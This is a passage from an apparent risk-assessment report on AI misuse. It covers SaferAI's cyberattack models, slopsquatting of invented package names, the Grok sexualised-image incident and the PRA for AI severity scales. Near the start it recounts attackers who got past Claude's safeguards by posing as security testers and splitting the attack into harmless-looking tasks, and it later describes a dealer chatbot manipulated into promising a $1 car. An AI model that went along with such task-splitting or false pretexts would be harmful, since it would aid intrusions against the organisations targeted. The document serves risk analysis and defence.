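When the system does most of the work, the attacker's own technical skill matters less. One person can also run many attacks at once, so the number of attempts may rise more than the chance that each succeeds. Uplift trials are less informative in this case. A better test is to have the system attempt a complete attack on a simulated network, and to record how often it needs human help.

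Anthropic described a largely autonomous attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the company, a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude in September 2025 to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm carrying out legitimate tests, and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important decisions.

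Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. An assessor who assumed the system would perform every step perfectly would have overestimated the attack's chance of success.

The case is harder to use for estimating marginal risk. A state-sponsored group can usually spy on organisations without Claude, so at least some of the break-ins might have happened anyway. The most plausible gain is in the number of targets, since a few people could work on many at once. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work does not measure the added harm, because Claude could do 90% of the work in an attack that the hackers would have carried out without it. The figures also come from Anthropic, whose product the hackers used, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

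### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

Murray and colleagues have made one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on this kind of misuse. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimate four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Together these give the expected damage per year in dollars:

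expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

This model includes the number of attacks and the size of the loss, while the three-factor formula gives only the probability of a scenario. Because it multiplies its four quantities, modest increases in each can add up to a large one. If AI raised each quantity by half, the expected damage would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

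The team set out the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), whose advisers included Wisakanto and Mallah from PRA for AI. For cyberattacks, it works like this:

1. Combine types of attacker, target and method, and select a small set of realistic scenarios.
2. Build a model of each scenario, using the four quantities and the stages of the attack.
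3. Estimate the risk without useful AI from past incidents, threat reports and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time.

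Each benchmark has 40 tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how quickly the fastest human team had solved them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Because the experts' estimates depend on benchmark scores, an assessor can update the results for a new model without questioning the experts again.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Asking experts about every scenario would have taken much longer, so the team also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the real ones. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they often predicted considerably less uplift, and they were more confident than the humans, especially about highly capable AI.

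In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI. It rose significantly further when the team assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. All four quantities contributed to the increases, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. Of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

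Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result of seven out of nine does not show that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

The baseline is also imperfect. It is meant to represent a world in which AI cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task, but some of its data come from the past two or three years. To justify using these data, the team cites GPT-4o's score of only 12.5% on Cybench in May 2024. That is still five of the 40 tasks, so a few attackers may already have been getting some help from AI. If so, the baseline is slightly too high and the estimated uplift slightly too low.

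Newer AI is a bigger reason for caution. When the team wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% on Cybench. Zhang reports that in 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of concerns about its cyber abilities. The results for the best AI available in 2025 therefore probably understate what attackers could gain from the best models now.

An assessor of the illustrative assistant could use the structure of these models but would have to change two things. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have got round the safeguards or use a modified open model. For the invoice gang, the assessor would need to add the 0.3 chance that the safeguards fail. The team also found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so its phishing scenario relies on scores from hacking tasks. Skill at those tasks is a poor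 guide to whether an assistant can imitate a managing director, so the assessor would need to test the assistant's writing separately.

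## Modelling opportunistic abuse of what the system does badly

An opportunist has no plan that an assessor could divide into stages. Nobody knows in advance which of an assistant's users will notice a mistake and see a use for it, but the estimate hardly depends on who they are. The assessor therefore estimates how many times a month people abuse the limitation and how much harm each case does. Insurers price burglary cover in much the same way, without knowing who the burglars will be.

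### From a limitation to a rate

Six quantities determine the loss. The table shows them, with invented figures, for the store chatbot that gives a staff refund to anyone who claims to work there.

| Quantity | Store chatbot | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| How often the limitation appears | 1% of 100,000 conversations a month touch on staff refunds | 1,000 customers |
| How many people notice it | 10% realise that the chatbot checks nothing | 100 customers |
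| How many act | 20% claim a refund they are not owed | 20 attempts |
| How often it works | 50% get the money before the accounts department objects | 10 refunds |
| What each case costs | $60 | $600 a month |
| How long a repair takes | Three months | $1,800 in all |

As a formula:

expected loss = N × s × n × a × w × c × T

Here N is the number of conversations a month, and s is the share in which the limitation appears. n is the share of customers in those conversations who notice it, a is the share of those who act on it, and w is the share of attempts that work. Each case costs c, and the repair takes T months. As in an event tree, each share applies only to the cases left after the previous step.

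The number of customers who notice the trick is probably the least stable of these quantities. If one customer describes it on a forum, others no longer have to discover it by chance. Suppose 5,000 customers read the post each month and the later shares stay the same. Then 1,000 of them claim a refund, 500 succeed, and the store loses $30,000 a month instead of $600. An assessor can allow for this by making separate estimates for before and after the trick is publicised.

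In the store, every loss needs its own abuser. Some limitations instead let one person collect from many victims, and then the main question is whether anybody at all has acted. Suppose an assistant recommends the same non-existent software package 500 times a month, and one in 5,000 of the people who see the name would register it to spread malware. The chance that somebody does so within a year is:

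1 − 0.9998⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

From then on, everyone who receives that recommendation is a possible victim, even if nobody else ever notices the mistake.

### Invented package names

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI and npm, the main public package registries for Python and JavaScript. The invented-package pathway, which security researchers call slopsquatting, depends on this. An abuser publishes malware under a name that a model keeps recommending, then waits for people to install it. The abuser never contacts the victims and doesn't know who they will be.

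*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these invented names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages the task needed. They then checked every name against lists of packages that existed in January 2024.

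Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Those models are now old, so an assessor should treat the figures as historical.

The study's findings on repetition may matter more to an abuser than the overall rate. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. A name that appears only once is useless to someone who wants to register it and wait for the system to repeat it, so an assessor should measure how often the system repeats an error as well as how often it makes one.

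The reported rates of invented names are lower bounds, because the researchers would have counted an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, and the researchers got the other names by asking the model. The rates therefore don't measure the share of users who are about to install something that doesn't exist.

### Newer measurements

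*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of the counting problem by also treating a package as invented if somebody first registered it after the model's training data ended. It separates "natural" inventions from "induced" ones, where the prompt asks for a package that doesn't exist. The natural rate is the better input for modelling opportunistic abuse, because most victims ask ordinary questions. The study's rates ranged from 0.22% to 46% depending on the model, according to *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* on the Czech site Root.cz.

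Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated Spracklen and colleagues' test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Churilov collected 199,840 answers to the same prompts and checked the package names in them against the live registries. Invented names made up 3.6–5.0% of package mentions and appeared in 2.2–3.4% of answers. The best commercial models of 2024 did about as well. The one open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the four commercial ones.

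Churilov, an independent researcher, corrected earlier versions of the paper in the current one. The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because earlier versions had counted some names as invented when they came from correct code that calls a real package by a different name. The models could not look anything up during the test, so an assistant with access to a package registry might do much better.

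Small models still do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models consulted relevant documents first. Because rates vary this much, an assessor has to measure the actual system, including any tools it has for checking names.

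### Who registers the names

Security researchers have shown that people install packages whose names AI models invented. In an experiment published in March 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an empty package under a name that AI models kept inventing. Root.cz reports that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months and that the Chinese company Alibaba copied the mistaken install command into its own documentation.

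A case from January 2026 had much lower numbers. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, describes how a model combined the names of two real packages into "react-codeshift", which didn't exist. The name entered a file of instructions for AI agents in October 2025, and people copied the file until 237 code repositories contained it. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. After the first day, the empty package had one to four downloads a day. He infers, plausibly, that these came from AI agents following the instructions.

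Download counts overstate the number of victims. Eriksen says a new npm package normally gets 60–100 downloads on its first day from security scanners and sites that copy the registry. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that two malicious Python spellcheckers had just over 1,000 downloads before they disappeared from PyPI. Some of those downloads were probably automatic too.

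Criminals also use plausible package names on a large scale. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, which Koi Security uncovered in October 2025, as one of the first big campaigns in which researchers recognised slopsquatting. Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours in August 2026. Some installed a program that steals data. But a plausible name can also deceive a hurried programmer who never asked an AI, so we can't tell from the names alone how many victims got them from one.

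Attackers who publish 800 packages in two days have a plan, but they don't choose their victims, so the rate model still applies. The modeller only has to raise the estimate of how many package names they claim.

Churilov offers the best evidence on how often anyone registers an invented package name. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Many of those 22 may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names.

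The study also accidentally tested the effect of publicity when a list of the 104 names that all five models invent was public for six months. People registered only one of them, about the same proportion as for unpublished names. This doesn't rule out a forum effect like the one at the store, because few people seem to have seen the list and the test could only have detected a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

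### The illustrative assistant in numbers

The illustrative assistant handles 10 million requests a month that involve installing packages. Suppose that 0.1% of the answers contain an invented package name, that in 5% of those cases someone has registered malware under that name, and that users install 10% of these packages without checking. Each harmful installation costs $20,000 on average.

1. 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 answers a month with an invented name
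2. 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 with a name that somebody has registered
3. 500 × 0.10 = 50 harmful installations a month
4. 50 × 12 = 600 a year
5. 600 × $20,000 = $12 million a year

This assumes that nobody fixes the problem during the year. A complete fix after three months would reduce the loss to 150 installations and $3 million.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. The table varies only the share of packages that users install without checking.

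| Installed unchecked | Installations a year | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | $2.4 million |
| 10% | 600 | $12 million |
| 50% | 3,000 | $60 million |

The highest figure is plausible. A programmer might look at an unfamiliar package before installing it, but an agent that installs software by itself may not, so the share could rise sharply when a developer gives the assistant access to a terminal.

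Churilov's results allow a rough check on the first two shares. If 2.7% of answers contained an invented name, a rate near the middle of those for the five models, there would be 270,000 such answers a month. The share of names with malware behind them is between 1 and 23 in 2,282, depending on what the uninspected packages contain. With the other inputs unchanged, the loss is between about $3 million and $65 million a year. The $12 million falls inside this range partly by luck, because the illustrative error rate is much lower than Churilov's and the illustrative share of registered names is higher.

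This check treats all names as equally common, but the 104 names that all five models invented account for about 42% of the invented mentions. An attacker who registered only those could reach far more than 5% of the affected users. The registries block some of these registrations. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

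The losses may also be very uneven. Suppose 599 of the 600 installations cost $1,000 each to clean up, and the other lets a thief into a large company and costs $11.4 million. The average is still $20,000. But if such a disaster happens at random, once a year on average, about 37% of years will pass without one, and the loss in those years will be only about $600,000. A developer who looked back on one such year could easily conclude that the assessor had exaggerated.

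For this pathway, the marginal risk is probably close to the total risk, because few people would type the name of a non-existent package unless an AI had suggested it. Some attackers would otherwise have exploited typing errors in the names of real packages, so the assessor should subtract the harm they would have done that way.

The most obvious repair is for the developer to have the assistant look up every name and drop those that don't exist. In this calculation, that would remove 9,500 of the 10,000 invented names a month but prevent none of the 50 harmful installations, because those packages do exist. Spracklen and colleagues reject simple cross-checking for this reason. The check would still help over time, since attackers can't register a name they never see. Checking a package's age and publisher would catch more of the malware, but would also delay some legitimate new packages.

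### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025, weak safeguards let users of xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised pictures of real people on a whim. The image feature launched on 29 December, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Grok posted the results publicly on the social network X, where other users could immediately see what it would do, so almost nobody had to discover the weakness alone.

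The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million public ones (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). By this estimate, about 65% of the images were sexualised. The figure for children implies roughly 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be about a fifth higher or lower from sampling error alone.

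An assessor can't use the 3 million directly as a count of misuse cases. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and that Elon Musk reposted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. Yet a summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes all 3 million as non-consensual, although consent makes no difference for the images of children.

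The case also shows why repair time matters. X limited the feature to paying users on 8–9 January and added technical blocks some days later. At the estimated pace, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. The harm also continued after the restrictions, as 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. For harms like this, the assessor needs to estimate both how long people can produce the material and how long it stays online.

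A count of images also does not measure how many people were harmed, because one user might make a hundred pictures of the same classmate or one picture each of a hundred strangers. To estimate the harm to victims, an assessor would need to know how many different people appear in the images.

### A chatbot that offered a car for a dollar

In December 2023, Chris Bakke got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. Bakke did not get the car, but he posted the conversation online, other people tried similar tricks, and the dealer took the chatbot down.

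The limitation was that the chatbot would agree to things it had no authority to promise. An assessor who treated its agreement as a successful attack would have recorded a loss of more than $50,000, when the actual loss was some staff time and embarrassment. In the rate model, an attempt "works" only if the company ends up paying.

Companies sometimes have to pay for what their chatbots say. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger was honest, so this was an accident, not misuse, and a tribunal might well decide differently if the customer knew the offer was a mistake. Still, the case is a reason for an assessor to set the cost of a chatbot's promises above zero.

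Smaller commitments could cost a company more than absurd ones. No manager will hand over a car for a dollar, but many would honour a $40 discount to avoid an argument. A hundred such discounts a month would cost $48,000 a year, and probably none would make the news.

### Abuse that nobody reports

Small abuses leave few records. A customer who gets an undeserved discount has no reason to mention it, and a programmer who installs bad software and has passwords stolen may never connect the theft with an AI assistant's advice. Incident databases are skewed towards sensational cases, so they are little help in counting small abuses.

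An assessor with access to two separate sources of reports can estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose complaints reveal 40 cases of abuse, an audit of the system's logs reveals 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The complaints caught 12 of the 30 cases in the audit, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all cases, the total is:

40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

The two sources together contain 58 different cases, so about 42 are in neither. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that a case in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. In practice, conspicuous cases tend to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

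Finding no abuse may mean only that the sample was too small. If auditors check 3,000 requests and find none, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the abuse rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, by a common rule of thumb. For the illustrative assistant, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 harmful installations a month. The actual rate is 50 in 10 million, or one in 200,000, so auditors would have to check about 600,000 random requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

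Developers can do better by sampling only answers where the limitation appears. Among the 10,000 answers with an invented name, one in 200 leads to a harmful installation, so a sample of about 600 would be enough. This requires a record of which names the assistant invented and some way to learn what users installed. Many developers will have only the record.

### Updates and new tools

A measured rate can go out of date whenever the developer changes the system. *PackMonitor* (2026), for instance, proposes monitoring a model's output during generation so that the model never invents package names. If a developer adopted a similar method and it worked, last month's error rate would be a poor guide to next month's. Assessors should therefore record which version they tested and repeat the measurement after each update.

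But they shouldn't assume that a limitation will disappear as models improve. The commercial models Churilov tested were about two years newer than those in Spracklen and colleagues' study, yet they invented package names at nearly the same rate. Updating a model also doesn't remove its old mistakes from the places where people have copied them. The 237 repositories in Eriksen's case would have kept sending agents to a non-existent package even if every model had stopped inventing the name. In such cases, the repair time should run until people have corrected the copies.

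New tools can bring new limitations. For example, an assistant that browses can invent web addresses as well as packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two small models for this by sending them 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, and collected 2.1 million web addresses. On 8 March 2026, the models invented a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later and used it to steal customers' payment details.

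It is harder to say how much of this abuse depends on AI. A criminal imitating a bank could think of an obvious domain name unaided. In one of Unit 42's cases, an attacker had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. Unit 42 takes this as confirmation that such names are predictable, but the case also suggests that criminals don't need a model's mistake to find them.

Unit 42's estimate of how many invented domains anyone could register also looks too high. It reports about 250,000, but says that only about 87,630 of the invented addresses had an unregistered main domain, and those addresses can't contain more than about 87,630 different domains. Unit 42 sells protection against this kind of attack, so an assessor should ask for the underlying data before using its total in a model.

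When an agent can run commands, an invented name may also lead directly to harm. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, 2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on several commercial applications. Agents invented the name of a code repository up to 85% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *HalluSquatting is the latest agentic AI exploit*. That figure is a reason to measure invented repositories separately once the assistant can download and run code, but it is a maximum and should not replace the 0.1% in the assistant's calculation, which is an average over ordinary requests.

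## Putting both kinds of pathway on one scale

For the illustrative assistant, the fraud estimate is a small chance of one large loss, and the package estimate is a yearly total of many small losses. To compare them, an assessor has to express both in the same units over the same period. In PRA for AI, assessors give each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band, then look up the pair in a table to get a risk level from 0 to 9.

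### Severity bands

The six severity bands start at the thresholds below. The bands also have thresholds or examples for unemployment, environmental damage, social disruption and conflict between states.

| Severity band | Deaths | Damage | One of the framework's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A $20 million theft |
| 2: Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A $500 million scam |
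| 3: Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4: Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5: Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6: Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

Wisakanto and colleagues set the death thresholds by starting at 21, multiplying by the next four Fibonacci numbers (34, 55, 89 and 144) in turn, and rounding the results. The bands widen quickly because the harm from AI can spread from a local incident to a whole society.

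They then converted deaths into other measures, apparently at about $10 million per death. At that rate, 40,000 deaths would equal $400 billion, so the $40 billion in their table is probably a misprint. The unemployment figures have a clearer error, with 12 million people in band 4 but only 15,000 in band 5. Neither affects the worked examples, which use only the first three bands.

The bands have no separate measure for lost privacy or humiliation, so an assessor has to convert such harms into dollars. It takes 2,000 exposed home addresses to reach band 1 if the assessor values each exposure at $5,000, but only 200 at $50,000. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, argue that deciding which consequences count is partly a political choice, which probabilities cannot settle. An assessor should therefore publish the dollar value it used along with the result, so that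 people who disagree can substitute their own.

### Likelihood bands and risk levels

There are nine likelihood bands, numbered 8 to 0. From band 8 down to band 1, each band covers odds ten times lower than the band before it. The table shows the risk level for each combination of likelihood band and severity band.

| Likelihood band | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
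| 8: 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

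Band 0 is for events that are impossible or nearly so, with odds longer than one in a trillion. No band covers odds between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, but few misuse pathways are likely to fall there.

The odds are more reliable than the examples given with them. One example for band 6 is rolling two sixes three times in a row, but the chance of that is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in band 4. The poker hands for bands 4 and 5 also seem to be swapped, since a straight flush is rarer than four of a kind.

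### Where the two results fall

The modelled chance that the invoice gang steals at least $10 million is 0.003 a year, so the expected loss is at least $30,000 a year. The expected loss from invented packages is $12 million, 400 times that minimum, but a single installation costs only $20,000, far below band 1. The table compares these results with two hypothetical attacks that have the same expected loss as the packages.

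| Scenario | Loss | Chance in a year | Expected yearly loss | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | $10 million | 1 in 330 | $30,000 | 3 |
| One harmful installation | $20,000 | Almost certain | $20,000 | None |
| All harmful installations in a year | $12 million | Probably above 1 in 10 | $12 million | 4 |
| Hypothetical attack | $200 million | 1 in 17 | $12 million | 5 |
| Hypothetical larger attack | $7 billion | 1 in 580 | $12 million | 5 |

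The invoice fraud and the year's installations are only one risk level apart, although their expected losses differ 400-fold. The hypothetical attacks rank above the installations even though their expected losses are equal. This may be reasonable, because a society can absorb a steady $12 million a year more easily than a sudden $7 billion. Troxell and colleagues point out that a single risk value hides whether harms are frequent and small or rare and large, so an assessor should report the expected loss and the risk level together.

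The levels are also too coarse to show uplift reliably. The gang's chance of success without the assistant is 1 in 1,000, at the bottom of likelihood band 6. The assistant triples that chance to 3 in 1,000, which is still in band 6, so the risk level stays at 3.

The comparison also depends on the period assessed. Over five years, the chance of the invoice fraud rises to 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, which moves the fraud up to level 4. The packages would cost $60 million over the same period but stay at level 4, because they were already in the top likelihood band and $60 million is still within severity band 1.

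### How small abuses disappear

Small abuses can disappear from the results in two ways. If the assessor enters one installation as the scenario, it is too small to receive a risk level. The yearly total reaches level 4, but a worse scenario in the same aspect group can still hide it.

The second problem is that the framework's report card shows only the highest risk level in each group for each type of analysis. Suppose the assistant's knowledge of software could also help somebody carry out the $7 billion attack in the table. The group that covers software knowledge would then show level 5, whether it contained one pathway like the invented packages or twenty. Twenty such pathways would cost $240 million a year, twenty times the expected loss from the attack.

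Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that minor scenarios would not dilute the most serious ones, as they would in an average. That makes sense for finding possible catastrophes. The framework also produces a matrix of all the scenarios and a log of the reasoning behind each one, which preserve the information about small abuses. But the matrix counts scenarios without adding up their losses, so a reader could easily miss a large total loss from small abuses.

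The framework allows assessors to enter yearly totals. Its severity estimates can draw on the number of affected users, and its accumulation operator covers small harms that add up. But an assessor following the recommended protocol skips the operators and may never think to enter a yearly total. For misuse, it would be safer to require one for every pathway that can recur, and to list the expected losses beside each group's highest level.

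Even a yearly total can be too small for the scale. If the developer fixes the invented packages after three months, the total is $3 million, which is below severity band 1 but still 100 times the expected loss from the invoice fraud.

### Dependence between steps

An assessor who treats the steps of a pathway as independent can put it in the wrong band. Suppose a $7 billion attack has five steps, and a typical attacker succeeds at each one 20% of the time. Multiplying gives:

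0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100

That is likelihood band 5 and risk level 4. But, as with the invoice gangs, those who get past the first step are probably the more skilled ones. If they complete each later step 80% of the time, the result is:

0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.082, or about 1 in 12

The attack is now in likelihood band 7 and at risk level 6.

The assessor should also wait until the end of the calculation to convert probabilities into bands, because converting them earlier makes the result less precise. In the fraud calculation, the chance of an attempt (0.5) and the chance that safeguards fail (0.3) are both in the band from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of success after that (0.02) is in the band from 0.01 to 0.1. Multiplying the ends of these bands gives a result anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, which covers three likelihood bands, while multiplying the original figures gives 0.003, which falls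 in only one.

### Pathways that share a safeguard

When two pathways depend on the same safeguard, both become more likely if it fails. In the fault tree for payment fraud, a phone call to the managing director would stop both the fraud that imitates a manager and the one that uses a hidden instruction. Suppose each fraud has a 4% chance a year of reaching the payment stage, nobody phones in 10% of cases, and each successful fraud costs $100 million. Each then has a 0.4% chance a year of succeeding.

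If the phone calls are independent, the chance that both frauds succeed in the same year is 0.004², or 1 in 62,500. But a company that does not phone about one payment probably does not phone about others. If a company either always phones or never does, the chance is:

0.1 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.00016, or 1 in 6,250

The expected loss is $800,000 in both cases, but a year with $200 million in losses is ten times as likely when the company has a fixed habit, which raises the risk level from 2 to 3. An assessor who adds up expected losses can therefore get the right average and still underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

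A Bayesian network can represent these connections. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which poor training and wrongly labelled data both affect the chance of a security alert, which affects the chance of discrimination. For the payment frauds, the company's phoning habit would be one cause with an arrow to each fraud. An assessor who learned that the company had stopped phoning could change one number and update both pathways.

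Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for groups of related pathways, though they say assessors still need simpler ways to build them. They also want better ways to model failures shared by several AI systems. Shared failures matter for misuse because one published jailbreak may work on many assistants, which would make every pathway that relies on their safeguards more likely at once.

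### Counting the same risk twice

Recording a pathway under two aspects does not distort the report card, where only the highest level counts, but it inflates the matrix and any sum of expected losses.

An assessor can also count one fact towards both likelihood and severity. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, give the example of a system's complexity, which can make failures both more likely and more damaging. They split it into the complexity of the model, which counts towards likelihood, and how far the system acts without supervision, which counts towards severity.

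This mistake is easy to make with yearly totals. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that a popular tutorial pushes the year's losses from invented packages above $200 million. That scenario belongs in severity band 2 and likelihood band 6, which gives level 4. An assessor might choose likelihood band 8 because harmful installations happen every week, and record level 5. But the $200 million already includes the losses from those weekly installations. The likelihood band should reflect only the chance that the year's losses exceed that amount.

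### Attackers who watch and adapt

The probabilities behind these levels describe what people will choose to do, and critics of terrorism risk assessment object to treating such choices like equipment failures. The dispute concerns a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security has used to set priorities:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success, given an attack × consequence

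The first two terms closely resemble the last two factors in PRA for AI's formula for misuse. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods based on this formula can be poor guides to where to spend money on protection. In the same year, the US National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* urged the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe its defences.

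*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) develops the objection with invented examples. In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and chooses the middle one. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too hard. The ranking was wrong because the attacker used it to make his choice, a problem that does not arise in predicting earthquakes.

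Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one attack or to 200,000 for both. Since B looks like the attacker's better choice, a defender relying on a simple assessment would put all the protection there. But if the attacker finds out beforehand that B will fail, he will try A.

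The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, depend on what the attacker can find out. In the last row, he chooses A if both attacks would work.

| What the attacker learns in advance | All protection on B | Protection on both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the best worst case. Protecting against both attacks is better by that standard, since its highest figure is 144,000 instead of 342,000. The defender doesn't need to know how likely each row is, but does worse than it would have with the alternative if the attacker has learned nothing.

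Past data can mislead the defender too. In a third example, the defender knows only the totals in the last row of this table.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Skilled and less skilled attackers both succeed more often with attack B, but attack A looks about four times as dangerous because skilled attackers usually chose it. If the defender blocks A and the attackers switch to B, their success rates will roughly double. An AI developer could misread its logs in the same way. One kind of jailbreak might appear to work best only because the most skilled users prefer it.

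For the invoice gang, adaptation reduces the benefit of a safeguard. If the developer halves the chance that the safeguards fail, from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk seems to fall by 0.0015 a year. But suppose every gang that the safeguards stop turns to a rival assistant, with which one attempt in 200 succeeds. The actual reduction is then:

0.5 × 0.15 × (0.02 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0011

About a quarter of the apparent benefit disappears.

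### Replies to the objection

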